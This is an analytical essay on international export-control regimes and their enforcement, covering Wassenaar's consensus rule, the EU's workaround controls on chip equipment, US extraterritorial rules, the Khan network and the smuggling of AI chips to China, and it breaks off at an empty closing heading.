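### Did the regimes slow proliferation?

There is little quantitative evidence on whether the missile regime slowed the spread of missiles. In a University of Pennsylvania paper, Knox (2017) compiled data on all ballistic missiles that states held as of May 2017 and traced their spread over time, worldwide and by region. He concluded that the regime had slowed it. But after the regime began in 1987, the Cold War also ended, the Soviet Union stopped supplying its allies, and several missile-owning governments fell. Comparing periods can't separate the regime's effect from the effects of these changes,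 and comparing regions helps only if the controls and the other changes affected regions differently.

In his review, Spector found that in 2018 ten states had both weapons of mass destruction and powerful missiles, a smaller group had powerful missiles alone, and the great majority had neither. The regime's worst setbacks were the growing arsenals of India, Iran, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan, none of which was a member while building them up (India joined in 2016). This pattern is consistent with the regime restraining its members, but equally consistent with it attracting only countries that don't want long-range missiles, which researchers call a selection problem.

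An invented example shows how large the error could be. Suppose that 10 of 40 countries want long-range missiles, and that half of those 10 will build them whether or not they join a regime. Twenty countries join, including two that want missiles, and one of those two builds them (5% of members). Of the 20 outsiders, eight want missiles and four build them (20%). Outsiders build missiles at four times the rate of members, although joining changed nobody's behaviour.

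Supplier regimes mainly aim to stop members from selling, not from building. A useful test of their effect would compare a country's sales of listed goods to risky buyers before and after it joined, then do the same for similar goods just below the listed threshold. If only sales of the listed goods fell, the rules would be the likely cause. Governments rarely publish licensing data in enough detail for this, partly because they promise each other confidentiality.

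The individual cases are therefore the better evidence, and they mostly show delay and added cost. India ran short of uranium but still built bombs. The Condor missile project ended, but North Korea and Iran built up their missile forces, partly by helping each other. Pakistan made its weapons with parts bought abroad, and the network around its scientist A. Q. Khan later sold the same technology to others. Brockmann, who is broadly sympathetic to the regimes, writes that controls alone won't stop a determined state with even modest industry. He thinks they allow time for diplomacy or pressure, and can still slow a country's move to the next generation of a weapon it already has.

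### More suppliers, inside and outside

| Group | Members at the start | Members now | Important states outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 7 | 48 | India, Israel, Pakistan, North Korea |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 7 | 35 | China, Israel, Iran, North Korea, Pakistan |
| Australia Group | 15 | 42 states and the European Union | China, Russia, Brazil, South Africa |

The record only partly supports critics' long-standing claim that expansion makes consensus harder and members less willing to share secrets. Brockmann finds that changes to the control lists became much more frequent as the groups grew. The Nuclear Suppliers Group made around 100 between 2010 and 2013, when it had more than 45 members. A typical change takes two to four years, which is slow for a fast-moving technology, but he notes that even fairly similar countries, such as those in the Australia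 Group, struggle to agree on new list entries or new members. The large groups have stalled on political questions, such as India's application and the American proposal on drones.

The biggest exceptions in these regimes came from large states, although the theory of denial, in which an agreement fails at its least threatened member, might lead one to expect them from small states with little at stake. The United States obtained the waiver for India and reinterpreted the drone rule, while China kept supplying Pakistan. Each had a strategic or commercial reason that outweighed the common rule, and each was too important to the group for the others to punish. The small members that disliked the Indian waiver gave way.

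New suppliers outside a group weakened its controls most when they offered a near-complete substitute for its members' technology. In 1990, Argentina could find no replacement for European missile technology. Thirty years later, a country unable to get American drones could turn to several other suppliers, and American officials cited that competition when they relaxed their own export rule.

Ford, who defended the 2020 change on drones as an assistant secretary of state, distinguishes the regimes on other grounds. He thinks the nuclear and chemical groups remain workable because even rival great powers would rather not see more states with such weapons. The missile regime and the Wassenaar Arrangement, he argues, are poorly suited to today's competition because they cover advanced conventional arms that rivals want for themselves and their friends. His role in the drone change gives him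 an interest in that conclusion, but the missile regime's record since 2017 is consistent with it. The nuclear case fits less well, because Washington and Beijing both opposed the spread of nuclear weapons in general but each made an exception for the partner it valued most.

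## What happens when rivals sit inside the regime?

Russia, Ukraine and the United States all belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, so it is the best available test of what a supplier regime can do when its members are in open conflict. It also matters more for AI than the other regimes, which deal with missiles and weapons of mass destruction, because its lists cover general dual-use goods such as chips and computers. Since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, members have agreed on some list changes and failed to agree on others, notably controls on chipmaking equipment and quantum computers. Many Western members have adopted those controls anyway.

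### From CoCom to Wassenaar

CoCom's 17 members began negotiating a successor in November 1993, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*. The diplomacy around the talks aimed partly to remove the obstacles keeping Russia out of the world high-technology market, so the embargo's main target was to become a partner. In CSIS's *Notes on Creating an Export Control Regime*, James Lewis, who has direct experience of creating regimes, recalls that everyone agreed export controls needed reform after the Cold War, but the Europeans wanted to shrink them and the Americans wanted to preserve them. Lewis adds that side benefits made the deal attractive, and compares them with the space cooperation that brought Russia income in the same years.

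The negotiators reached agreement in December 1995. CoCom had closed the year before, and its members had kept applying its restrictions without a common body.

Wassenaar has 42 members and two lists, one for munitions and one for dual-use goods. Technical experts work on proposed changes during the year, and a plenary meeting in Vienna each December adopts those that every member accepts. The lists do not name forbidden buyers. The arrangement's stated purpose is to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of arms anywhere, and each government decides for itself which customers would contribute to one.

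Suppose a Dutch firm wants to sell a listed machine to a buyer that Washington distrusts. CoCom's decisions had to be unanimous, so the American delegate could have blocked the sale. Under Wassenaar, the Dutch government decides alone. If the United States has already refused essentially the same sale, the Dutch need only inform the Americans that they have approved it.

Wassenaar accepted that veto in exchange for a broader membership. Sweden, Switzerland, Austria and Finland, which had made side deals with Washington during the Cold War, joined as full members. So did India, South Africa, Mexico and several former members of the Soviet bloc. Wassenaar is also much more open than CoCom was. It publishes its lists and a yearly statement, and its officials brief governments outside it. Brockmann notes that its members share information on some of the licences they grant as well as those they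 refuse, so a government can learn about a worrying build-up that refusals alone would not reveal.

Lewis thinks the "big tent" had drawbacks, because it brought in states that did not make the full range of technologies, and a smaller group would reach consensus more easily. He also points out that Wassenaar's founders designed it around hardware with measurable performance and dealt with software mainly where it accompanied controlled hardware. AI model weights would fit that design badly.

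China, Israel and Taiwan remain outside the arrangement. For AI, this means it includes a rival that makes few advanced chips but leaves out China, the rival that most worries Washington, and Taiwan, where most of the best chips are made.

### What passed and what did not

The Wassenaar Arrangement's plenary met nine months after Russia invaded Ukraine, for the first time since 2019. The *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022) reports that members, still including Russia, adopted several new controls. The table compares these with the results in the *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024) and the *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025).

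| Plenary | New controls | Existing entries revised | Entries removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Supersonic flight technology; rim-driven motors for submarines | High-performance computers, some lasers, equipment for jamming satellite navigation | None reported |
| 2024 | Sub-orbital spacecraft; technology for making metal powders used in 3D printing | Directed-energy weapons, control systems for submersibles, some chipmaking substrates | None reported |
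| 2025 | None reported | Lasers, cameras, seabed survey equipment, ceramic composites | Some temperature sensors; underwater vision and light systems |

The 2023 meetings also produced results. The European Commission's *2024 Update of the EU Control List of Dual-Use Items* (2024) incorporated decisions that all four regimes made in 2023, and mainly added new goods.

The consensus rule did not paralyse Wassenaar, though new controls seem to have become rarer. The evidence for a decline is thin because the chairs' statements are short diplomatic summaries, some of the 2022 changes may have been nearly ready before the war, and a revision can loosen a control as easily as tighten it.

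The regimes made few changes to their lists in 2024 because Russia's behaviour made it hard to reach agreement, according to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025).

Outsiders can't check whether Russia blocked a given proposal, because the members keep their discussions confidential. The best clue is what the EU later added to its own control list without the regimes' agreement. The University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* (2025) explains that some of the additions address risks on which the regimes could not reach unanimity, although every EU state agreed on them. These additions include quantum computers, equipment for making advanced chips, and some advanced chips. Russia may not have vetoed every proposal that failed, and other members may have had doubts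 and been content to let Russia object.

A difference between the two groups of items might explain Russia's choices. Russia builds submarines and supersonic aircraft, and may see some benefit in keeping the technology from other countries. It has to import chipmaking equipment, so a common control on that equipment could only hurt it. But Western sanctions already deny Russia the equipment, whatever Wassenaar decides, so a veto might instead be meant to protect supplies to China or to retaliate. The public record does not establish Russia's motive.

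### Two kinds of entry in European law

The EU has one list of dual-use goods, Annex I of its Dual-Use Regulation, and all 27 states must require a licence to export anything on it. The Commission updates the list each year without going through the full legislative process, but it can't add whatever it considers dangerous. Article 17 of the regulation lets it follow commitments that member states "have accepted as members" of the international regimes.

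For years this meant copying decisions the regimes had already made. In May 2025 the member states told the Commission that they had all accepted commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", to control additional items. The Commission read Article 17 as covering these commitments even though Wassenaar had not added the items to its list. The resulting update took effect on 15 November 2025.

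The September 2026 update, C(2026) 6323, has the same two sources. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports that the update includes decisions that Wassenaar, the Australia Group and the Nuclear Suppliers Group took in 2025, along with additional commitments that EU states accepted within Wassenaar. The first group includes no decisions from the missile regime, either because it changed nothing that year or because its changes did not affect the EU's list. The update became law as Delegated Regulation 2026/2288 and took effect on 20 November, according to AEB's *Check your material master* (2026).

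All 42 Wassenaar members are expected to control an item once the group decides to, while an additional commitment covers only the states that made it. A Dutch exporter needs a licence in both cases, but an Indian or Turkish exporter needs one only under a Wassenaar decision, unless its own government has chosen to do more.

An entry's number shows its source. Wassenaar entries have numbers such as 3B001, and Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* (2025) describes a new "500 series" for items that the regimes have not agreed. The 2026 chip additions are in that series. Entry 3B501 now covers equipment for depositing molybdenum and ruthenium, for extreme ultraviolet lithography and its masks, and for cleaning single wafers, and entry 3A501 covers more types of integrated circuit. Wassenaar's own changes in 2025 concerned goods such as lasers, cameras and ceramics, so the EU has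 relied mostly on the 500 series to control the technology behind AI.

Bollhalder (2026), in *EU-Dual-Use-Kontrollliste*, a guide for Swiss exporters, calls these extra entries the EU's own controls, going beyond the regimes. That is accurate in substance, since the 42 Wassenaar members never agreed to them. But the Commission can add them only by describing them as commitments by Wassenaar members. That description does not fit Cyprus, which belongs to the EU but not to Wassenaar.

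That power was also limited to five years from September 2021, and the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) argued in July that it should continue for another five.

Neither route is fast. The decisions of the December 2024 plenary took 345 days to become EU law, and those of December 2025 took 351. Exporters in other countries may face the same rule months earlier or later.

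### Acting together without a decision

The EU adopted many of these controls late. Several governments, including Britain, Canada, France, Japan, the Netherlands and Spain, had already put the same quantum and semiconductor items on their national lists, using similar technical wording. The United States followed in September 2024. Crowell & Moring's *European Commission Revises Dual-Use List* (2025) notes that the EU's 2025 update brought it closer to the US controls.

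The states involved did not need to found an organisation. Wassenaar's lists set a minimum, so members can control more than the lists require without breaking a promise. The American decision to treat large drones as less sensitive than the missile regime's rules suggest loosened controls, which is much harder to reconcile with a common standard.

Washington gave other governments a reason to join. Its new rule required a licence to export the listed items to almost any destination, but included an exception, called Implemented Export Controls, for countries that had adopted equivalent controls on the same item. If a government copied the entry for quantum computers, its companies could buy those computers without an American licence. A country can qualify for one technology and not another. The arrangement resembles the bargain the United States offered neutral suppliers in the Cold War.

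Most listed goods can move between EU member states without a licence. The Commission's report explains that general authorisations also let firms export certain items to certain destinations without applying for each sale. The EU removed Russia from these authorisations in May 2022, which let it target a fellow Wassenaar member without asking Wassenaar to name a target.

Working around a veto works best when the state that cast it cannot supply the goods. Russia has no advanced lithography machines to sell to a buyer the Netherlands has refused, so its veto keeps the control off the common list but does not give the buyer another supplier. If Russia were an important maker of chip equipment, the other suppliers would need its cooperation.

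### What the workaround gives up

Even when national control lists are similar, each government words its own entries, so a buyer refused in one country could look for a supplier in another with a narrower entry. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) describes a partial remedy in EU law. The Commission publishes the national lists, which in July 2026 came from Spain, the Netherlands and Finland. Any member state may then require licences for goods on another state's list, but it doesn't have to.

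Legal authority is another weakness. A government whose export law lets it control only what the regimes have agreed to control cannot join such an arrangement until it changes the law. The Commission had this problem and solved it by reading Article 17 broadly. A company that lost a large sale might ask a court whether a commitment shared by some members of a regime counts as one accepted in the regime.

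The controls also lose some of the legitimacy that comes from wide agreement. When a Dutch official refuses a sale under an entry that Russia, India and South Africa have accepted, the buyer's government cannot easily present the refusal as Western policy. If only American allies apply the entry, that government has a much better case for complaint, and perhaps for retaliation. Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade* mentions China's restrictions on critical minerals as a reason for European caution. It also gives the argument for acting through the EU: the Netherlands came under American pressure to restrict sales by the lithography company ASML, and a common European control means that no member state has to face such pressure alone.

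Members may also share less information. They report refusals to export goods on Wassenaar's lists, but do not have to report refusals of goods that are only on their national lists. States with such national controls can share those refusals privately, and probably prefer to because Russia receives what goes through the regime. Wassenaar's other members would then know less about who is trying to buy the most sensitive goods.

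### When the blocked rule is a limit on the members themselves

Consensus caused more trouble at a weapons conference in Geneva in November 2026, where the objecting states were ones whose own conduct the proposed rule was meant to limit. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, and its members decide by consensus. Most of them came wanting to negotiate a binding protocol on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human decisions.

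*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how that demand shrank over five days. Early in the week a clear majority backed a proposal to conclude the protocol by 2028, and a dozen states supported a one-year deadline. By Thursday evening the main clauses were all in square brackets, the usual mark of disputed text, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday the chair's screen showed a "framework protocol", which would mostly restate existing law.

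The majority then made a series of concessions during the night. The protocol became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". Under a new draft at about two on Saturday morning, states would negotiate an instrument including prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and neither was in the draft by half past three. The final text commits states to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its content or legal force. Russia and the United States can each block it again at the next stage.

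Løvold writes for Lex International and clearly favours a treaty, and some of his account rests on what delegates said in the corridors. But the change in wording is undisputed, and it shows how much two determined states could remove from a text that most others wanted.

The majority can negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as Løvold urges, but that would help them less than the chip workaround helped Wassenaar members. The countries that control chip equipment in parallel make it themselves, so they deny it to others whether or not Russia agrees. A treaty on autonomous weapons without Russia and the United States would leave two of the main military powers free to build and use them. It might still create a norm, or make it awkward for the two countries' allies to cooperate with them.

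For AI, this means that the consensus rule hinders efforts to deny technology to other states less than it hinders mutual restraint. A few suppliers of a scarce machine can withhold it without the other members' agreement. But if China or the United States vetoed a limit on training runs, the limit would bind only the states that matter less.

### Why keep the rule?

Despite these costs, majority voting would not obviously work better. Wassenaar cannot force a member to license exports as the others wish. If the other 41 members outvoted Russia on chip equipment, Russia would ignore the decision or leave, and the 41 would be left with a control they can already adopt without a vote. Majority voting could also have alarmed the members whose cooperation matters more than Russia's. France joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group only after Kissinger promised that it would decide by consensus, and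 the United States would be unlikely to let other governments restrict its exports by outvoting it.

Keeping a rival in the regime also has some value. Russia sells arms to many countries, and its membership gives the others a standard by which to criticise those sales, even if it often disregards the criticism. Between 2022 and 2024, members agreed new controls on submarine motors, supersonic flight and sub-orbital craft, all of which Russia could in principle supply. No public data show how faithfully Russia applies these controls, but a new group of Western states could not have asked it to apply them.

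Members outside the Western alliances are another reason to keep some serious work in the full regime. India, South Africa and Mexico take part in the same decisions as the United States and Germany, and India chaired the plenary in 2023. If the main suppliers moved all their serious work into a smaller group, these countries would have less reason to keep their control lists up to date, and some could become transit points for buyers evading the controls.

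Removing Russia would also leave disagreements among allies, which would carry over into any new organisation. Vaughan and Feng (2022), in *Washington's Multilateral Export Control Impasse*, expect a new regime made up only of American allies to struggle, because China trades far more with those allies than the Soviet Union did and threatens many of them less directly. Cutting off Chinese customers would also cost chip companies revenue that they need for research.

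## Who enforces when the leak is in another country?

Controlled goods often leave the supplier's country legally and are diverted in another, where officials may have no law against the diversion and no reason to care. The supplier regimes have no inspectors or police to follow the goods. Governments have tried to fill this gap by applying the strongest supplier's law abroad, by requiring every state to police its own territory, and by tracking the goods.

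### More routes, more borders

In October 2023 the United States extended its chip licensing rules to 43 more countries. Some of them had begun trading far more chips, according to the analyst Emily Benson, whom Lind and Mastanduno cite. A smuggler who can use any of the 43 has 43 routes with one stop and 1,806 with two (43 × 42). Officials can't watch them all, so they watch the places where many routes meet, chiefly the first sale and the large ports, though another government usually controls the ports.

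Investigations slow down when they cross borders. An American agent can demand records from a company in California, but needs a foreign government's help to get them from a freight firm abroad, and another government's help if the goods moved on to a third country. Lind and Mastanduno report American officials' estimate that Chinese and Russian buyers can set up a shell company, a firm that exists mostly on paper, within days. Exposing its illegal purchases may take years. The Toshiba-Kongsberg sale also took years to come out, although both exporters were in countries allied to the United States.

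### The Siberian pipeline

In 1982 the United States tried to make its allies' companies comply with its embargo. West European firms were helping the Soviet Union build a gas pipeline from Siberia, and much of their equipment, especially the turbines and compressors, relied on American technology. *Transatlantic Sanctions Policy* (Nephew, 2019) cites estimates that the pipeline would raise Europe's imports of Soviet gas from about 25.5 billion cubic metres in 1980 to nearly 54 billion by 1988. Some American officials had opposed the pipeline for years because they feared it would give Moscow leverage over Europe.

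Poland's communist government declared martial law on 13 December 1981. Sixteen days later, President Reagan suspended licences for high-technology exports to the Soviet Union, including oil and gas equipment, reportedly giving the allies five hours' warning. The State Department then threatened to extend the ban to European firms as it bargained for tighter limits on credit to Moscow. A deal with France collapsed, and on 18 June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to those firms.

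The European Community (1982) objected to the new American rules that August and described what they covered. Companies in other countries needed American permission to re-export American oil and gas machinery to the Soviet Union. Foreign subsidiaries of American companies needed permission even to export goods and technology that weren't American. Many other foreign firms needed it to export equipment they made under licence using American technical data, in some cases no matter how long ago they had received the data.

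The European Community argued that international law lets a state regulate what happens on its territory and what its nationals do, and that neither basis covered European companies exporting from Europe. "Goods and technology do not have any nationality," it wrote. It also pointed out that the United States had used its foreign-policy powers rather than its national-security powers, and that the United States had its own laws against foreign boycotts that tried to enlist American firms. No court settled the question because, as Cogswell notes, the legal challenges were cut short when the sanctions ended.

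European companies began to comply. Then in late July the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, told Parliament that it was wrong for one very powerful nation to stop firms fulfilling existing contracts. One after another, European governments ordered their companies to ignore the sanctions. In late August France threatened to requisition the factory of Dresser-France, the French subsidiary of an American company, and complete its order. The United States responded by banning the firms that defied the sanctions from American trade. The bans also hurt the firms' American partners, and members of Congress began drafting legislation to reverse them.

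The allies also suspected that Washington was protecting its own exporters. Reagan refused to stop selling grain to the Soviet Union. In 1981 he had asked Japan to keep Komatsu from selling pipelaying machines to the Soviets. According to Nephew, ten days after Japan's prime minister agreed, the Commerce Department licensed Komatsu's American rival Caterpillar to make the same sale.

On 9 November 1982, Reagan's advisers debated whether to end the sanctions (National Security Council, 1982). Malcolm Baldrige, the commerce secretary, thought the sanctions were at their most effective and would weaken within a couple of years as companies worked around them. He worried that the French company Alsthom-Atlantique would take over General Electric's turbine rotor business. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, replied that Alsthom had shown no sign of doing so and that most observers thought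 it would need at least two years. The two men disagreed about what to do but gave similar estimates of how long the leverage would last. George Shultz, the secretary of state, expected the Soviets to finish the pipeline eventually and did not want the sanctions still in place when they did.

Reagan lifted the sanctions on 13 November. In his radio address, he said the allies had agreed to approve no new Soviet gas contracts while they studied alternatives, to strengthen controls on strategic goods, and to monitor their financial dealings with Moscow (Reagan Library, 1982). He had called the agreement more effective than the sanctions in his diary (Reagan, 1982, *Diary Entry*). Weinberger had told the council that, apart from the pause in gas contracts, it was basically an agreement to consider an agreement. The British and French foreign ministers presented the lifting as a purely American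 decision. European firms signed contracts worth $1.5 billion with the Soviets in the next six months.

Washington could pressure companies as long as their governments did not intervene. Once those governments ordered them to deliver, the companies faced penalties whether or not they complied. The United States therefore needed its allies only to stay out of the dispute, but it lost even that cooperation by interfering with signed contracts while sparing its own farmers.

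### How American law reaches foreign chips

The United States has since built a much stronger version of the same tool. Its de minimis rule covers a foreign product if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value, normally 25%, or 10% for a few destinations. A European machine worth $100 million with $20 million of such parts is therefore covered only where the 10% threshold applies. In October 2023 the United States cut the threshold to zero for some advanced lithography equipment, so any amount of controlled American content is enough.

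The Foreign Direct Product Rule, which dates from 1959, lets Washington control foreign-made products based on how they were made. A processor designed in Shanghai and manufactured in Taiwan may contain no American parts, but the factory uses American machines and the designers use American software. Washington can therefore require a licence for the chip if it is bound for a listed buyer or use. Lind and Mastanduno quote the analyst Emily Kilcrease as saying that virtually no chip in the world can be produced without American machines or software. Hamamoto (2026) counts 11 types of the rule in *Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR) Explained*, a guide for Japanese exporters.

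The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added versions of the foreign direct product rule for chipmaking equipment. The same set of rules placed new controls on 24 types of equipment, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024). The added versions can cover a foreign machine because of a single component, if that component comes from a plant whose major equipment derives from certain American technology, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Semiconductor Production* (2024). Almost every chip factory has such equipment, so almost any modern machine with a chip in it could be covered if it is of a listed type and going to a restricted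 destination.

The rule's clearest success came in 2020, when Washington used it against the Chinese company Huawei. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which depended on American machines, stopped making Huawei's chips that September. No other foundry could make chips as advanced, and Huawei's revenue fell by almost 30% in 2021. In 2023, however, Huawei released a phone with an advanced chip from a Chinese factory. The rule also works only if manufacturers know who their customers are. In 2024, analysts found a TSMC-made component in one of Huawei's AI processors, although TSMC had not knowingly supplied Huawei since 2020.

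The rule also gives foreign firms a reason to remove American technology. Suppose a toolmaker earns $150 million a year in China from a machine with one American part, and replacing the part would cost $200 million. Under a 25% threshold, the firm has no reason to replace it. Under a zero threshold, the firm loses the Chinese business unless it replaces the part, which would pay for itself in 16 months. Something similar may have happened with satellites, where strict American controls encouraged foreign manufacturers to avoid American components. Lind and Mastanduno report that American firms' share of the world market fell from 63% to 41% between 1998 and 2005, although foreign competitors would probably have gained some of that share anyway.

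Chinese chipmakers have the same incentive. According to an analysis in The Republic of Agora (2024), broad American controls have sped up China's efforts to develop its own tools and buy more from other countries. The 2024 rules make it harder for other countries' toolmakers to escape the controls by replacing American parts, because they would also have to replace every chip made with American equipment. This strengthens Washington's hold for now, but gives its partners more reason to resent it and, over a decade or so, to build alternatives.

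The 1982 quarrel is recurring over the MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), it would end the Dutch company ASML's sales and maintenance of chipmaking equipment in China, which could cost the company as much as $9 billion in revenue. EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits* (2026) reports that the bill would target immersion machines, the most advanced type ASML can still sell there, and give allies 150 days to align their own controls. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) argues for similar measures: a presumption of denial for all lithography exports to China and restrictions on servicing immersion machines already there. Servicing limits appeal to enforcers because a factory can't easily hide a machine from the engineers who maintain it.

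*U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (People's Daily Online, 2026) reports that the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise" in December 2026 and that the EU's trade commissioner also objected. The Chinese state owns the outlet and welcomes such disputes, but the objections resemble those of 1982. The Dutch government would find it harder than Thatcher's did to tell its companies to ignore Washington, because ASML depends on American components that would take many years to replace.

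Extraterritorial rules work best on large, visible companies that need American technology. A shell company set up last month has no American business to protect and can close. To enforce its rules against such buyers, the United States depends on the police and customs officers of the country where the company operates.

### The Khan network

Nuclear smugglers had already exploited countries with weak controls. Abdul Qadeer Khan, the Pakistani metallurgist whose network sold weapons technology, worked for a Dutch engineering firm in the 1970s and took back to Pakistan designs for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. From the late 1980s his network supplied Iran, then North Korea and Libya. Libya wanted a complete enrichment plant with about 10,000 centrifuges, and the network divided the work so that few of the companies involved could see what they were helping to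 build.

A factory in Malaysia machined thousands of centrifuge parts for Libya and sent them to Dubai, where the businessman who had ordered them was based. The manufacturer said it had believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry, and Malaysian police accepted this. Neither Malaysia nor the United Arab Emirates belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and neither had an export-control system designed to catch such a sale. In October 2003 American and British intelligence traced a shipment to a German-owned cargo ship, the BBC China. The German and Italian governments helped divert the ship to an Italian port, where officials removed the parts.

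The network also exploited weak points outside Malaysia and Dubai, using engineers and workshops in Switzerland, Germany, Turkey and South Africa, all members of the group by then. Admitting Malaysia would have given it the group's common lists and notices of refused sales, but someone would still have had to recognise an unusual aluminium tube. Pakistan, whose own bomb depended on Khan's work, pardoned him in 2004 and never let foreign investigators question him directly.

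### A duty on every state

The United States launched the Proliferation Security Initiative in May 2003 to help close these gaps. More than 100 states have endorsed it, saying they will use their existing laws to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction and related goods, for instance by searching ships in their ports or allowing others to board vessels that fly their flag. The initiative has no treaty, staff or budget, and it creates no new right to board a foreign ship on the high seas. American officials credited it with the seizure from the BBC China, although the intelligence work had begun earlier and Germany and Italy might well have helped without it.

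A promise to search ships on request is easy to make for a state that is rarely asked, and valuable when a state with a busy port keeps it. China, India and Indonesia, which lie on important shipping routes, have not endorsed the Proliferation Security Initiative. The promise also works only if someone knows which ship to search. Intelligence agencies can follow a cargo of centrifuge parts because such cargoes are rare, but thousands of ordinary-looking servers are too common to follow that way.

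UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted unanimously in April 2004, goes further by binding every UN member, including states that had no part in writing it. It requires them to control the export, transit and re-export of goods related to weapons of mass destruction, as well as the brokers and financiers involved. This addressed the problem Khan had exposed, because a state can no longer claim that its companies' foreign sales are none of its concern.

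States have been much better at reporting than at enforcing. By the UN committee's 2022 review, about 185 of the UN's 193 members had submitted at least one report on their laws. The committee's reviews have found that legislation has grown steadily but is weaker in areas such as transit, brokering and financing. The reviews mostly record whether a law exists, so they can't show whether customs officers open containers or courts convict anyone. The committee has only a handful of experts and no power to punish a state that does little.

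Still, the duty can lead states to adopt export-control laws over time. Malaysia passed its Strategic Trade Act in 2010, six years after Resolution 1540, and the United Arab Emirates adopted an export-control law in 2007. Both also had other reasons, including American pressure and the wish to attract high-technology trade. The resolution covers AI chips only if they are related to weapons of mass destruction. A similar duty for AI would need a Security Council vote, and China, which can veto any resolution, would have no reason to help enforce controls aimed at itself.

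### Smuggled AI chips

Estimates of how many AI chips smugglers bring into China vary widely. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand arrived in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. It inferred the total from scattered evidence because nobody records the trade. The Financial Times used sales contracts and company filings to estimate that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips arrived in about three months of 2025. These documents are firmer evidence of the sales they cover, but they miss the rest.

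Criminal cases give a third, much narrower measure. *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) totals the value of the chips in four American cases filed between November 2025 and October 2026. Prosecutors charged 11 people, two of whom have pleaded guilty. If a chip costs about $50,000 as part of a complete server, $974 million would buy about 20,000 chips, or a seventh of the think tank's middle estimate for 2024 alone. The comparison is rough because the cases cover different years, but it suggests that prosecutors have reached only a small part of the trade.

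The largest case concerns Super Micro Computer, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia chips. *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026) reports that prosecutors charged three people with smuggling at least $2.5 billion worth of servers, more than the total for all four cases. The $2.5 billion probably includes everything the suspected intermediary bought, and the four-case total only the goods that prosecutors say reached China. In October 2026 the Department of Justice announced the arrest of another suspect, the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles (*California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026).

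In Faisal's account, the four cases follow a similar pattern. A front company buys the servers legally from an American supplier, the paperwork names a customer who never receives them, and a broker in Southeast Asia sends them on to China. The first sale looks lawful, so closer checks help only if the seller investigates the customer's business. Dent (2026) reports in *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* that American officials have found gaps in Nvidia's checks. Nvidia knows far more than any customs office about who buys its chips, but it earns money on each sale, as Toshiba Machine did.

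### What transit states have been willing to do

Malaysia, where a factory once made parts for Khan's network, has become an important transit state for AI chips. In July 2025 its government began requiring a permit under the Strategic Trade Act to export, tranship or transit high-performance American AI chips. The rule also used the Act's catch-all control, which requires exporters to give 30 days' notice of suspect shipments. The Act, passed partly to stop nuclear smuggling, let Malaysia act on chips without first negotiating to add them to a control list.

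Malaysia had something to gain by helping, because it was negotiating over American tariffs and its growing data-centre industry needs Nvidia's chips. If its help depends on access to those chips, Washington can withdraw that access, but Malaysia can then relax its checks.

Singapore has helped in a more limited way. In February 2025 its prosecutors charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had misled server suppliers about where the equipment would end up. The government said it was not obliged to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but would not tolerate companies using deception to get around them. Fraud law covers a buyer who lies to the supplier, but it would not obviously cover a sale in which everyone told the truth and the goods then went to China.

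Washington has also put pressure on transit states. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that shipments of advanced chips to five countries will need American licences, with an exception for companies based in the United States. This gives the five governments a reason to police the trade if doing so can win them easier access. But licensing also delays honest buyers, who may turn to Chinese suppliers, and smugglers can move to another country.

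### Too few inspectors

Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, contrasts the smuggling cases with the small budget of the agency enforcing export controls. In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security had a budget of about $191 million and fewer than 600 employees, many working on licences rather than investigations. The United States exported roughly $2.1 trillion of goods that year, or about $3.5 billion for each employee. Most of those goods needed no licence, but officials still have to find the suspicious shipments among them. Nvidia alone earned $130.5 billion in revenue in the year to January 2025, equivalent to the bureau's annual budget about every 13 hours.

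The bureau can send officers abroad to check that a buyer still has its servers, but it needs the host government's cooperation and has very few officers. One reportedly covered Southeast Asia and Australia. Officers also see only what is in the building that day. Choudhury reports that the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly used fake equipment to deceive an American inspector, and EconoTimes describes an inspection involving 2,107 servers. More staff would help, but if each visit needs a local official's consent, a transit state that doesn't want trouble with China can limit the checks by being slow to answer.

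### Tracking the chip

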